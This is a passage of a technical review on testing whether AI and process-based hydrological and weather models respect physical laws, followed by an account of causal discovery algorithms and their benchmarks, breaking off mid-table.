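Li and colleagues chose and checked the tolerances using 18 reference models that obey the laws and 59 with a deliberate fault. They include a test in the benchmark only if the correct models pass it and the faulty ones fail for the intended reason. In the water-budget test, three correct models had errors close to zero and the leaking model had an error of 15%. The largest error among the other models was 2.5%. Any tolerance between 2.6% and 15% would have passed and failed the same models.

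Some of the faulty models show how a test can miss an error. One sets its storage to whatever value balances the budget, so it satisfies the equation but fails a check that each store stays within its physical limits. Another caps runoff at 25 mm a day, which is harmless in ordinary storms. The extreme-rain test missed this fault on 4 of 10 sets of artificial weather. Li and colleagues therefore require a model to pass on three sets, which would expose the fault in 116 of the 120 possible choices of three.

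### What the benchmark found

Li and colleagues tested 32 models: 3 of the correct reference models, 7 AI-based models and 22 process-based models, which calculate river flow from equations for processes such as snowmelt and evaporation. Among the models with scores on at least five tests, only the reference models passed every test that applied to them. The process-based models passed 76% of their scored tests and the AI-based models 74%.

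The second figure is weak evidence about purely data-driven models, because only one of the seven AI-based models is purely data-driven. That model passed 5 of 11 scored tests. Of the other six, five are saved versions of one network with water conservation built in, and one is a hybrid with a process-based core. Together these six passed 93 of 122 scored tests, or 76%.

About 49% of the 1,184 pairs of model and test had no score. In 499 pairs, the model did not report the outputs that the test needed, and in another 80, the inputs or time steps were incompatible. A model that reports only river flow can't fail a water-budget test, because nobody can check its evaporation or storage. A pass rate therefore means little unless it comes with the number of tests that were scored.

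Every model balanced the long-term water budget, but some did so in physically impossible ways. One process-based model stored 363 mm of water in soil that could hold only 320 mm. Another balanced its budget over the whole record but not in 133 of 1,316 individual storms. In the most common failure, 20 of 27 models showed no change in any part of their budget when the test withdrew 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, probably because they have no term for such withdrawals.

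### A flood-forecasting network

The purely data-driven model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence of weather data and carries a memory of earlier steps. Its developers built it for flood forecasting and released it publicly. It failed these six tests:

| Change in the input | Requirement | Network's result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to 10 times larger | at least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% |
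| 120 mm of rain added on one day | runoff does not fall on any later day | falls by 0.18 mm a day |
| No rain for two years | runoff declines | stays near 0.3 mm a day |
| Air 3 °C warmer | runoff falls by at least 0.10 mm per mm of added evaporative demand | 0.088 mm |
| Snow falls as rain instead | runoff changes by at most 5% of that rain | 8.4% |
| Same weather supplied hourly instead of daily | runoff differs by at most 10% of precipitation | 73.8% |

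The extreme-rain result is more serious than the hourly one. The test added 526 mm of rain to a catchment whose soil could hold 320 mm, yet the network predicted only 35 mm of runoff. FourCastNet had a similar problem with cyclones stronger than those in its training data. The hourly error occurs because the network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treats each hourly rate as a daily total. A user can avoid this error by supplying daily data.

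The network also passed some informative tests. It did not respond to rain before the rain fell, and it predicted more runoff from a storm on wet ground than on dry ground.

All these results come from an invented catchment with artificial weather, and Li and colleagues had to estimate several of the network's usual inputs. They acknowledge that they can't always distinguish a violation of physics from a poor response to unfamiliar data. In an early run of the hybrid model, the value they chose for one missing catchment attribute changed two verdicts.

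### How far does physics fix the right answer?

The network came close to passing the warming test. Runoff changed in the right direction in every run, but by too little for three of the five sets of weather. The run in the table would have passed with a threshold of 0.08.

Conservation of water does not supply the threshold, because it doesn't determine how much evaporation rises when evaporative demand increases. If rain stays the same and storage does not change over the long term, the law requires only that runoff fall by exactly as much as evaporation rises. In a very wet catchment, nearly all the extra demand becomes evaporation, so runoff falls by almost 1 mm for each extra millimetre of demand. In a desert, nearly all the rain evaporates already, so the fall is close to 0.

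Li and colleagues describe their tolerances as conventions. Their simple conserving model lost 0.20 mm of runoff per millimetre of demand in the same test, so 0.10 is a reasonable minimum for this catchment, but missing it by 0.012 is still weak evidence of a fault. The drop in runoff after added rain is clearer evidence, because it has the wrong sign. Conservation alone doesn't rule out this drop, since the missing runoff could in principle have gone into storage. The test also assumes that added rain never makes a catchment retain more water than was added.

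The test result also depends on which of the network's inputs are changed to represent warming. These include fixed descriptions of each catchment, some of which summarise its long-term climate. When Li and colleagues updated these climate summaries to match the warmer weather, the predicted runoff responded more strongly.

### How should a river respond to warming?

Hydrologists disagree about how much warming should change runoff in real rivers. Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, raised the temperature inputs of several networks and left the rain unchanged. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often predicted more runoff in the warmer climate, although higher evaporation should have reduced it. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States made this mistake less often.

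Two years later, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) also tested the size of the response. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* compares three networks with three process-based models on 212 catchments around the Great Lakes. All six use evaporative demand, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited, as an input. The researchers calculated it separately with the Hamon formula, which uses temperature and day length, and the Priestley–Taylor formula, which also uses radiation.

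The two formulas give similar results in today's climate, because warm days also tend to be sunny. If the air warms by 4 °C and sunlight stays the same, the Hamon formula gives a much larger increase in demand than the Priestley–Taylor formula. Earlier research found that formulas like Hamon's exaggerate the effect of warming. A model that has learned how demand affects rivers should therefore predict a smaller loss of flow with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon.

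The process-based models predicted a median decline in average flow of 17% to 25% with the Hamon formula and 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM predicted nearly the same losses with both formulas, and its median decline with Priestley–Taylor was 20%. It had apparently learned to rely on temperature itself.

The network trained on 531 catchments did no better, with a median decline of about 25%. To find out why, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of catchments with almost equal rainfall. When one catchment was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less river flow and 20% more evaporative demand, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. By the Priestley–Taylor formula, 4 °C of warming without extra sunlight would raise demand by only 9% to 14%. Sunlight confounds the relation between temperature and river flow, and the network seems to have attributed the effects of both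 sunlight and warming to temperature.

This explanation is convincing, but the experiment can't prove that the smaller losses are right. Nobody has observed these rivers in a climate 4 °C warmer, and projections from process-based models also differ. The test changes temperature but not sunlight or humidity, which creates combinations that were rare in the training data. Wi and Steinschneider point out that poor predictions are to be expected for such combinations.

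Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, which compares two LSTMs with four traditional models on 148 catchments in northeastern North America. One LSTM was also trained on 1,000 other catchments, many in warmer places. It was the most accurate model on past data, and its average annual flow responded less to warming than that of any traditional model. With 20% more precipitation, its median increase in flow was 31.1%, compared with 31.1% to 35.5% for the traditional models.

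Martel and colleagues say that these differences alone don't show which response is more realistic. They prefer the larger network because of further tests, including simulations of catchments that serve as analogues for a changed climate. They also argue that a network trained on many climates may not have to extrapolate when a cold catchment warms.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. At least three of the four traditional models in the second study estimated evaporative demand from temperature, so they may exaggerate the effect of warming. A network that predicts less water loss than they do could be closer to the truth. But the networks received only temperature, rain and snow as weather data, which cannot separate the effect of a warmer climate from that of a sunnier one. Adding warm catchments to the training data does not remove this confounding if those catchments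 are also sunnier.

Models can also be tested on real warming. Bohl (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on data from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. The LSTM was the most accurate overall, but the hybrid models generalized better to the warmer climate. This test uses measured river flow as the reference, although it covers only the warming that has already happened.

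Process-based models are not a reliable reference for floods either. *AI sharpens flood forecasts* (2026) describes a Cornell University study that tested six flood models on 1,000 years of simulated climate. AI-based models did better than purely physics-based ones, but all struggled under future conditions.

### Wind and pressure in storms

In the atmosphere, some laws link variables at a single moment, so researchers can test one forecast map without a second run. In a mature cyclone, air circles the centre at a speed that depends on how steeply the pressure rises outwards. This relation, called gradient wind balance, is

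v²/r + cv = (1/ρ) ∂p/∂r,

where v is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, ρ the density of the air and p the pressure. The constant c represents the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude.

A wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre of a tropical cyclone requires the pressure to rise outward by about 0.6 hPa per kilometre. Half that gradient would balance a wind of only about 35 metres per second. A forecast that combined the stronger wind with the weaker gradient could look realistic on a map but be physically inconsistent.

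Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a test of Pangu-Weather and Aurora on about 200 tropical cyclones outside their training periods. Both models predicted the storms' paths well. But the winds they predicted departed notably from gradient wind balance, particularly near the centre, and the inner cores tended to be too large. Friction and rapid changes disturb the balance in real storms too, so a departure counts as a fault only if it is larger than the one in a trustworthy reference.

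Small errors in a forecast can cause large errors in its physical balances, because the balances depend on gradients. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023. The regional AI model Bris had a relatively low average error, but fine-scale noise in its output produced unrealistic gradients and disrupted several of these balances.

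Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, which examines tropical cyclone forecasts by four AI models, again including Pangu-Weather and Aurora. The models always underestimated the strongest winds, but they reproduced the storms' warm cores and the inflow of air at low levels, and kept different physical fields consistent. The two findings are compatible, because a model can get these broad features right and still violate an exact balance near the centre.

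Another approach is to compare the errors in two linked variables. If a forecast misjudges a storm's pressure, it should misjudge the winds accordingly. In *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models*, Afargan-Gerstman, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this link in forecasts of three storms that hit the United Kingdom in February 2020. The errors were less strongly correlated in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in a physics-based model. For Storm Ciara, GraphCast had the smallest average pressure error, 2.1 hPa, but the largest wind error, 1.6 metres per second.

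Afargan-Gerstman and colleagues conclude only that the AI models may overlook physical constraints. Three storms are a small sample. A weak correlation could also have a harmless cause, since a model with very small pressure errors would have little error to pass on to the winds.

### Building the law into the model

Developers can also design a model so that it can't break a physical law. A mass-conserving LSTM divides the incoming rain among internal stores, using fractions that always add up to 1. Each store then releases some of its water to the river, except for a "trash cell", which accounts for water that leaves the catchment in other ways.

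In Wi and Steinschneider's experiment, this network conserved water but often sent far too much to the trash cell, sometimes two to five times the evaporation estimated from satellite data. Like the ordinary LSTM, it responded to warming in much the same way whichever formula for evaporative demand they used. They then added a limit:

river flow = outflow from the other stores + max(0, trash − demand).

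Any water in the trash cell beyond the evaporative demand now returns to the river. With this change, the network's response to warming closely followed that of the process-based models. On rivers outside the training data, the network remained more accurate than process-based models with settings taken from nearby rivers.

The limit assumes that all lost water evaporates, which is wrong where people divert water or where it flows underground to another catchment. It also makes the network's predictions depend on the formula for demand. With the Hamon formula, the constrained network predicted the same large losses as the process-based models.

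Researchers disagree about whether such constraints have to reduce accuracy. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) describes the trade-off between accuracy and physical interpretability as unresolved. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports a process-based model that matches the accuracy of deep learning on three continents.

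Chaopeng Shen, who helped develop the hybrid model tested in HydroTuring, says in Penn State's *AI powered model predicts floods improves water management worldwide* that the physics-based part of such models "guarantees basic behavior". HydroTuring's results only partly support this. The hybrid passed the extreme-rain and warming tests and the water-budget tests that applied to it. But when snow was replaced with rain, the model's runoff changed by 34.8% of that rain, and adding rain reduced later runoff by 0.28 mm a day.

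The five versions of the mass-conserving network had budget errors below 0.001%, yet each failed between two and six other tests. When a storm doubled in size, one version produced 1.17 mm of extra runoff for each extra millimetre of rain. It also produced less runoff from a storm on wet ground than on dry ground. Mass conservation allows both responses, because the model can take the extra water from storage or add the missing water to it.

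A physical law built into a model holds in every situation, including those no test covers, but it constrains only the behaviour it describes. A test can examine any behaviour of a finished model without access to its code, but only in the cases someone tries. Developers can also tune a model to pass published tests, so Li and colleagues allow evaluators to add private ones.

A model can satisfy every conservation law and still have a wrong causal relation. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain a year and evaporates 500 mm, and evaporation rises in proportion to demand. If 4 °C of warming without extra sunlight raises demand by 11.5%, evaporation rises to about 558 mm and river flow falls to 442 mm. A model that has learned the effect of sunlight as an effect of temperature might predict a 20% rise in demand instead, which gives 600 mm of evaporation and 400 mm of river flow, and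 these also add up to 1,000 mm.

Conservation of energy doesn't expose the error either. Evaporating the extra 42 mm takes about 3 watts per square metre, and the model can balance its energy budget by passing that much less heat to the air. The conservation laws fix the totals of water and energy, but they don't determine how warming changes the split between evaporation and the other terms. To find that out, researchers need measurements or a theory of evaporation that separates the effect of temperature from that of sunlight.

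## What can causal discovery recover from data?

Causal Shapley values and causal dependence plots both need a complete causal graph, which physical laws rarely provide. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data. With enough data and the right assumptions, they can find which variables are directly linked and, in some cases, which variable in a linked pair is the cause. In benchmarks, however, they make many mistakes, and an algorithm that does well on one kind of data often does poorly on another.

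### What independence reveals

Many of these algorithms look for independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among records with the same value of the third.

In the barometer graph, P ← C → Y, the needle and the wind vary together. Among records with the same pressure drop, differences in the needle's position come only from instrument error and do not help predict the wind.

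The chain P → C → Y implies the same pattern. If all the variables are normally distributed, the equations C = P/2 + E′ and Y = 2C + N, where E′ has variance 1/2, even produce the same joint distribution as the original equations. Pushing the needle up by one unit would raise C by half a unit and the wind by one unit in this chain, but would change neither in the original graph. The reversed chain, P ← C ← Y, fits the data too. Records of all three variables can therefore show that no arrow runs directly between needle and wind, but not whether moving the needle would change the wind through the pressure.

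In the earlier example, glucose is a common effect of diabetes and breakfast. Diabetes and breakfast are independent across all patients but dependent among patients with the same glucose level. A chain or a common cause would produce the opposite pattern, so an algorithm can infer that both arrows point to glucose.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs are in the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same common effects of unlinked causes. Independences alone can identify the class, but not which graph in it is correct.

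Causal discovery requires assumptions, as Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues explain in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023). Under the Markov condition, every independence that the causal graph implies also holds in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the graph implies every independence in the data. Many algorithms also assume that the graph has no loops and that the data include every common cause of two measured variables.

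### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns these ideas into a procedure. It starts with a link between every pair of variables. It then tests each pair for independence, first with no other variable held fixed, then with each single neighbour held fixed, then with each pair of neighbours, and so on. Whenever it finds independence, it removes the link and records which variables were held fixed.

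Next, PC looks for variables X and Y that are both linked to Z but not to each other. If Z was not among the variables held fixed when X and Y became independent, Z must be a common effect, and PC draws X → Z ← Y. Finally, if directing a remaining link one way would create a new common effect or a loop, PC directs it the other way. It leaves the other links undirected.

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) works through a graph with four variables. Adding a glucose meter to the diabetes example gives a graph of the same shape, in which the meter's reading depends only on the glucose level.

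| Stage | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | all six pairs have a link |
| Nothing held fixed | diabetes and breakfast are independent | five links remain |
| One variable held fixed | given glucose, the reading is independent of diabetes and of breakfast | three links remain, all to glucose |
| Common effects | diabetes and breakfast became independent without holding glucose fixed | diabetes → glucose ← breakfast |
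| Remaining directions | an arrow from the reading to glucose would create a new common effect | glucose → reading |

PC finds every arrow in this graph. In the barometer example, it would find the links P – C and C – Y but not their directions. If C were missing from the data, PC would report a direct link between the needle and the wind, because it assumes they have no hidden common cause. A related algorithm called FCI allows for hidden causes, but usually leaves more of the graph undecided.

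The answers also depend on the independence test. A common choice is the partial correlation, which for one fixed variable Z is

ρ(X, Y | Z) = (ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_YZ)/√[(1 − ρ_XZ²)(1 − ρ_YZ²)],

where ρ_XY is the ordinary correlation of X and Y. A value of zero implies conditional independence if the variables are jointly normal, but not in general. With limited data, the test can also miss a weak dependence, and PC then removes a true link. One such mistake can affect later tests. *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* points out that the original algorithm's result depends on the order in which it tests the pairs. A later version, PC-stable, fixes this by waiting until the end of each round to remove links.

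### Other ways to find a graph

Score-based search scores each graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. A common score, the BIC, subtracts (k/2) log n from the log-likelihood, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of records. Checking every graph soon becomes impossible as variables are added, since five variables already allow 29,281 graphs without loops. The best-known algorithm, GES, therefore adds links one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the score, until none helps. It then removes links in the same way. GES also assumes a form for the relations, typically linear with normal noise. Even with unlimited data, it finds only the equivalence class, because graphs in the same class get the same score.

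LiNGAM can also find causal directions within an equivalence class, by assuming linear relations with noise that is not normally distributed. Suppose X and N are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2 and a residual of X − Y/2, which depends on Y because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. LiNGAM can therefore identify X as the cause, since only regressing Y on X leaves an independent residual. If X and N were both normally distributed, both regressions would leave independent residuals, and LiNGAM could not determine the direction.

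NOTEARS replaces the step-by-step search with continuous optimisation. It looks for a matrix W of effect sizes that predicts every variable from the others with the smallest squared error, subject to

tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables, W ∘ W squares each entry of W, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The left side is zero only if the graph has no loops. With two variables and effects a and b in opposite directions, it equals 2 cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. To find directions, NOTEARS in effect assumes that the noise in every variable has the same variance, so its results depend on the units of measurement.

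Records over time provide more information, because an effect cannot precede its cause. A variable X Granger-causes Y if the past values of X improve predictions of Y made from the past values of Y and all the other recorded variables. This shows a real causal effect only if the data include every common cause and no effect acts within a single time step. If an unrecorded pressure drop moves a barometer's needle on Monday and strengthens the wind on Tuesday, the needle Granger-causes the wind without affecting it.

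PCMCI adapts PC to time series. Ordinary independence tests find too many links when successive values resemble each other, as daily temperatures do. PCMCI first shortlists the likely direct causes of each variable from the past values of all the variables. It then tests for an arrow from an earlier value of X to the present value of Y while holding the shortlisted causes of both fixed. Like Granger causality, it assumes no hidden common causes and no effects within a time step. It also assumes that the causal relations stay the same throughout the record. A later version, PCMCI+, allows effects within a time step.

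### When effects cancel

Without faithfulness, PC can get a graph entirely wrong. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give this example:

X₁ = N₁

X₂ = X₁ + N₂

X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

The true graph has the arrows X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃ and X₂ → X₃. Let the three noise terms be independent and normal with variance 1. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. Since X₂ = N₁ + N₂, the covariance of X₂ and X₃ is 1 − 1 = 0. The variables are jointly normal, so X₂ and X₃ are independent. The negative effect of X₂ on X₃ exactly cancels the positive correlation that X₁ creates between them.

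PC therefore removes the link between X₂ and X₃ in its first round. The other two links remain after all the tests. Because X₂ and X₃ were independent without holding X₁ fixed, PC treats X₁ as their common effect and draws X₂ → X₁ ← X₃. This graph omits one true arrow and reverses the other two. It implies that raising X₁ would change neither X₂ nor X₃, when in fact raising X₁ by one unit would raise both by one unit.

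With more data, PC would only return this graph more reliably. Score-based search with the BIC would select the same graph, because it fits the data perfectly with two arrows instead of three. Kugler and colleagues, however, use non-normal noise, so X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated but still dependent. A general independence test could detect this link, but a test based on correlation would still miss it.

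Defenders of faithfulness argue that exact cancellation is a coincidence. In a linear model whose effect sizes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, its probability is zero. This argument is weaker for systems that regulate themselves. For example, a good thermostat keeps indoor temperature nearly independent of outdoor temperature by using heating to offset the cold.

Near-cancellation can also hide a dependence when data are limited. If the coefficient 2 in the third equation becomes 2.1, the correlation between X₂ and X₃ is about 0.04. With 1,000 records, a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect it about three times in four. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,000 records.

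Researchers therefore use a stricter assumption, strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. Unlike exact faithfulness, this assumption often fails. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) simulated non-linear systems with six variables and few arrows in *Since Faithfulness Fails*. Only about half of the systems satisfied the assumption for λ = 0.03, and about 20% for λ = 0.1. The share fell further as the graphs became larger or denser.

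### Simulated data that reveal the answer

The true causal graph of a real system is rarely known, so developers usually test algorithms on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the usual simulations accidentally reveal the causal order. Each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect.

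They measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that sorting does no better than chance. In their simulations, which followed common practice, varsortability averaged more than 0.94.

They then built a deliberately trivial method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. On graphs with 50 variables, it performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar algorithm. When the researchers rescaled every variable to have a variance of 1, the trivial method did no better than one that orders the variables at random, and NOTEARS also did far worse. NOTEARS had been relying on a shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues define the term for image classifiers.

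Changing a variable's units can reverse the causal direction that NOTEARS infers. Suppose B = A + N, where A and N are independent and have variance 1. NOTEARS compares the total squared error for the two directions and favors the lower one. For A → B, the total is the variance of A plus the variance of B that A leaves unexplained, or 1 + 1 = 2. For B → A, it is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so NOTEARS favors the correct direction. If A is recorded in units ten times smaller, the totals become 101 and 52, and NOTEARS favors the wrong direction.

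Sorting by variance even solves the cancellation example. The variances of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting them gives the true order, and regression then recovers all three arrows. But multiplying X₁ by 10 puts it last in the order, and the method returns the same wrong graph as PC.

Real data may lack this clue. Varsortability was only 0.57 in a well-known dataset on protein signalling, and neither NOTEARS nor the other algorithms showed the consistent pattern seen in simulations. Rescaling also doesn't remove every clue from simulated data. In a chain where every effect size and noise variance is 1, the correlations between neighbours rise along the arrows, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87, so their order still reveals the direction.

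The problem also affected a climate benchmark, the Causality 4 Climate competition, where ordinary regression on the raw data beat causal discovery algorithms because large coefficients happened to indicate causal links.

### Neural methods with their assumptions met

Neural networks can represent non-linear relations that simpler methods miss. To test how well they could recover causal graphs under ideal conditions, Olko and colleagues generated 90 datasets from small neural networks, each with five variables and about five arrows. They then fitted networks of the same design, with a separate network for each variable and each possible set of direct causes. They scored every possible graph, so no failure could be due to a poor search.

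With 2,500 records, the method found the correct equivalence class for 34 of the 90 datasets, and with 8,000 records, it did so for 35. On average, almost 25% of the links were wrong. Of ten datasets examined more closely, six had graphs outside the correct class that scored at least as well as the best graph inside it.

Olko and colleagues blame near-violations of faithfulness. The datasets the method solved with 20 records had an estimated λ of around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 records all had λ below 0.05. They also tested four published neural methods on graphs with ten variables and found a correlation of −0.46 between λ and the number of errors. This supports their explanation but leaves much of the variation in errors unexplained. They used data from randomly generated networks and acknowledge that real systems may behave differently.

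### Rankings that change with the data

The broadest recent comparison is *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems with known graphs. Of these, 1,000 are artificial. Another 100 represent everyday processes, such as how wildfire smoke affects people's behaviour and health, and the remaining 100 are built around scientific formulas, such as the one that converts a barometer reading to sea-level pressure.

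The main score, F1, combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the method finds. A perfect graph scores 1. The control puts the variables in random order and regresses each on those before it. The table shows average scores with 1,000 records per system and no interventions.

| Method | Artificial | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
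| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES (related to GES) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

PC barely beat the random-order control, and NOTEARS and LiNGAM sometimes did worse. The comparison puts PC at a disadvantage because PC can leave a link without a direction when the benchmark expects an arrow. PC also reported far fewer false arrows than the control. On the scientific formulas, its graphs needed an average of 31 corrections, compared with 108 for the control. But an empty graph would need only 18 to 50 corrections, one for each arrow in the system.

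Adding records helped less as the dataset grew. On artificial systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. On the scientific formulas, replacing 200 of the 1,000 records with results of interventions raised GIES's score from 0.47 to 0.52 and TabCausal's from 0.47 to 0.53.

The ranking changed again on 13 real datasets with published graphs. FoundCause fell to 0.21, while CDFM, another pretrained model, came first with 0.39. Scores varied widely between datasets, so a few datasets strongly affect these averages. Li and colleagues also caution that nobody has independently verified that the published graphs are correct, so an algorithm could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

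Physical test systems reduce this uncertainty. Two of the 13 datasets come from Causal Chambers, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel in which researchers can intervene on some quantities and measure how others respond. The physics of these devices is simple enough to establish their causal graphs. CausalRivers similarly provides time series of river flow with a graph of which measuring points affect which. The directions in this graph are known because water flows downstream. Rivers are still a demanding test because rain can raise two tributaries at once, and a method that assumes no hidden common causes may report a link between them even though neither feeds the other.

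### Pretrained discovery models

FoundCause, TabCausal and CDFM are models trained to do causal discovery using many simulated datasets with known graphs. Given a new dataset, they produce a graph without a separate search. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a network with about 139 million parameters, trained on simulated systems with 2 to 50 variables. For each pair of variables, the network estimates the probability of an arrow in each direction and the probability of a hidden common cause.

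Pretraining does not remove the limits on what data can reveal. Blöbaum and colleagues note that the training data act as a prior, a set of assumptions about which systems are likely. If the new data fit a chain and a common cause equally well, the model can only select whichever appeared more often among similar systems in training. This helps if real systems resemble the simulated ones, but the new dataset alone cannot confirm that they do.

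In its developers' tests, FoundCause had an average F1 of 0.531 on 14 real and partly simulated datasets, compared with 0.516 for the next-best method. The gap between this result and the 0.21 in CausalArena may come largely from the choice of datasets. High scores on simulated systems are also hard to interpret, because the test systems may resemble those used in training. Since others can train on a benchmark once it is published, Li and colleagues have released only half of their simulated systems and plan to add new ones.

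### The call for explicit standards

Kugler and colleagues argue that the field lacks agreed standards for deciding which assumptions are reasonable and what a benchmark result means. They demonstrate the problem with 50-variable systems that have the non-normal noise that LiNGAM requires. On random graphs, a score-based method called FLOP made fewer errors than a version of LiNGAM, although FLOP identifies only the equivalence class and picks a graph from it at random. Random graphs usually have so many common effects that few directions are left to guess.

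The result reversed for chains without common effects. A chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 graphs, one for each variable that could come first. FLOP found the right links but had to choose their directions arbitrarily, and LiNGAM did better. A developer could make either method look better by choosing the shape of the test graphs.

Kugler and colleagues suspect that removing such patterns from benchmarks only replaces one bias with another. For example, one way of removing the variance pattern also restricts the effect sizes, which brings the simulated systems closer to violating faithfulness. Some real time series may also have a genuine variance pattern, in which case using it would be legitimate.

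They propose that researchers treat every such pattern as an assumption, state when it is likely to fail, and test each method as the assumption gradually breaks down. For instance, LiNGAM gets worse as the noise approaches a normal distribution, and FLOP gets worse as the graph becomes denser. A hydrologist or a doctor would find these results more useful than a single ranking, because they could choose a method whose assumptions their own data are likely to meet. They may know whether some assumptions hold, such as those about the order of events in time. Faithfulness is harder to judge, because in the cancellation example the data look exactly as they would if X₁ were the common effect.

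## Can causal discovery and effect estimation check a trained model?

Causal discovery algorithms can help researchers check a trained model by running the same algorithm on observations and on the model's output to see whether the two graphs agree. The algorithms make too many mistakes for either graph to be treated as the true causal structure. Researchers can also estimate a single effect from data and compare it with the model's response. Some developers instead build a causal graph into the model.

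### Comparing two graphs

In *Causal networks for climate model evaluation and constrained projections* (2020), Nowack, Runge and colleagues compared graphs for 20 physics-based climate models. They started with daily maps of sea-level pressure for 1948–2017 from a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) and reduced them to 50 regional patterns for each season. They ran PCMCI on the 50 time series, looking for influences that take up to 30 days, and kept the 400 to 500 strongest of 24,500 possible arrows. Finally, they extracted the same 50 patterns from each climate model's output and repeated the procedure.

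They scored agreement with F1, using the reanalysis graph in place of the true one. Suppose it has 500 arrows, a model's graph has 400, and 300 match. Then 75% of the model's arrows are in the reanalysis graph, and the model has 60% of the reanalysis arrows, so

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6/(0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67.

An arrow counts as a match if it has the same direction and sign and a delay within six days of the original.

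The graphs seem to capture something characteristic of each model. In simulations of the pre-industrial climate, graphs from separate 70-year stretches of one model's run matched each other better than they matched graphs from other models. Models that share code, such as the relatives of the UK Met Office's HadGEM, also had similar graphs. Graphs from randomly coupled noise matched those of the climate models very poorly.

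Models whose graphs were closer to the reanalysis also simulated rainfall over land better, with a correlation of 0.7 across the models. The correlation was 0.5 in Africa and South Asia, and was not significant in Australia or Indonesia. Simpler measures of how well a model places its storm tracks also correlated with better rainfall simulation, but more weakly. The score is therefore useful for ranking climate models, but a network of merely predictive links might rank them just as well.

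Ricard, Falasca and colleagues (2024), in *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity*, also compared the sizes of effects. In their graph of observed sea temperatures in nine regions, a rise of one standard deviation in the El Niño region raises the South Pacific temperature by 0.13 standard deviations a month later. They checked 27 climate models against such estimates. Some models had realistic temperatures within each region but unrealistic links between regions, or the reverse. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out hidden confounders, and aim only for a better approximation than correlations give.

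### A related test of AI weather models

The closest counterpart for AI weather models is a study that tests predictive relationships and makes no causal claim. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) studied the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the circulation around the Arctic. They took 772 winter dates when the index was close to neutral in the lower stratosphere and asked which earlier conditions predicted how it would change next.

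The researchers tried 7,875 summaries of the wind, temperature and wave activity over the preceding 2 to 30 days. They kept the 283 that divided the dates into two groups in which the index reliably developed differently, including in winters they had set aside. They then searched for a second condition within each group, which produced 672 combinations. For each combination, they ran GraphCast, FengWu and Pangu-Weather from one group of dates and compared the average and variance of the predicted index with those in ERA5. The table shows the errors for days 6 to 10.

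| Model | Error in the index's average | Error in the index's variance | Temperature error (°C) | West–east wind error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 0.09 | 0.11 | 2.17 | 5.49 |
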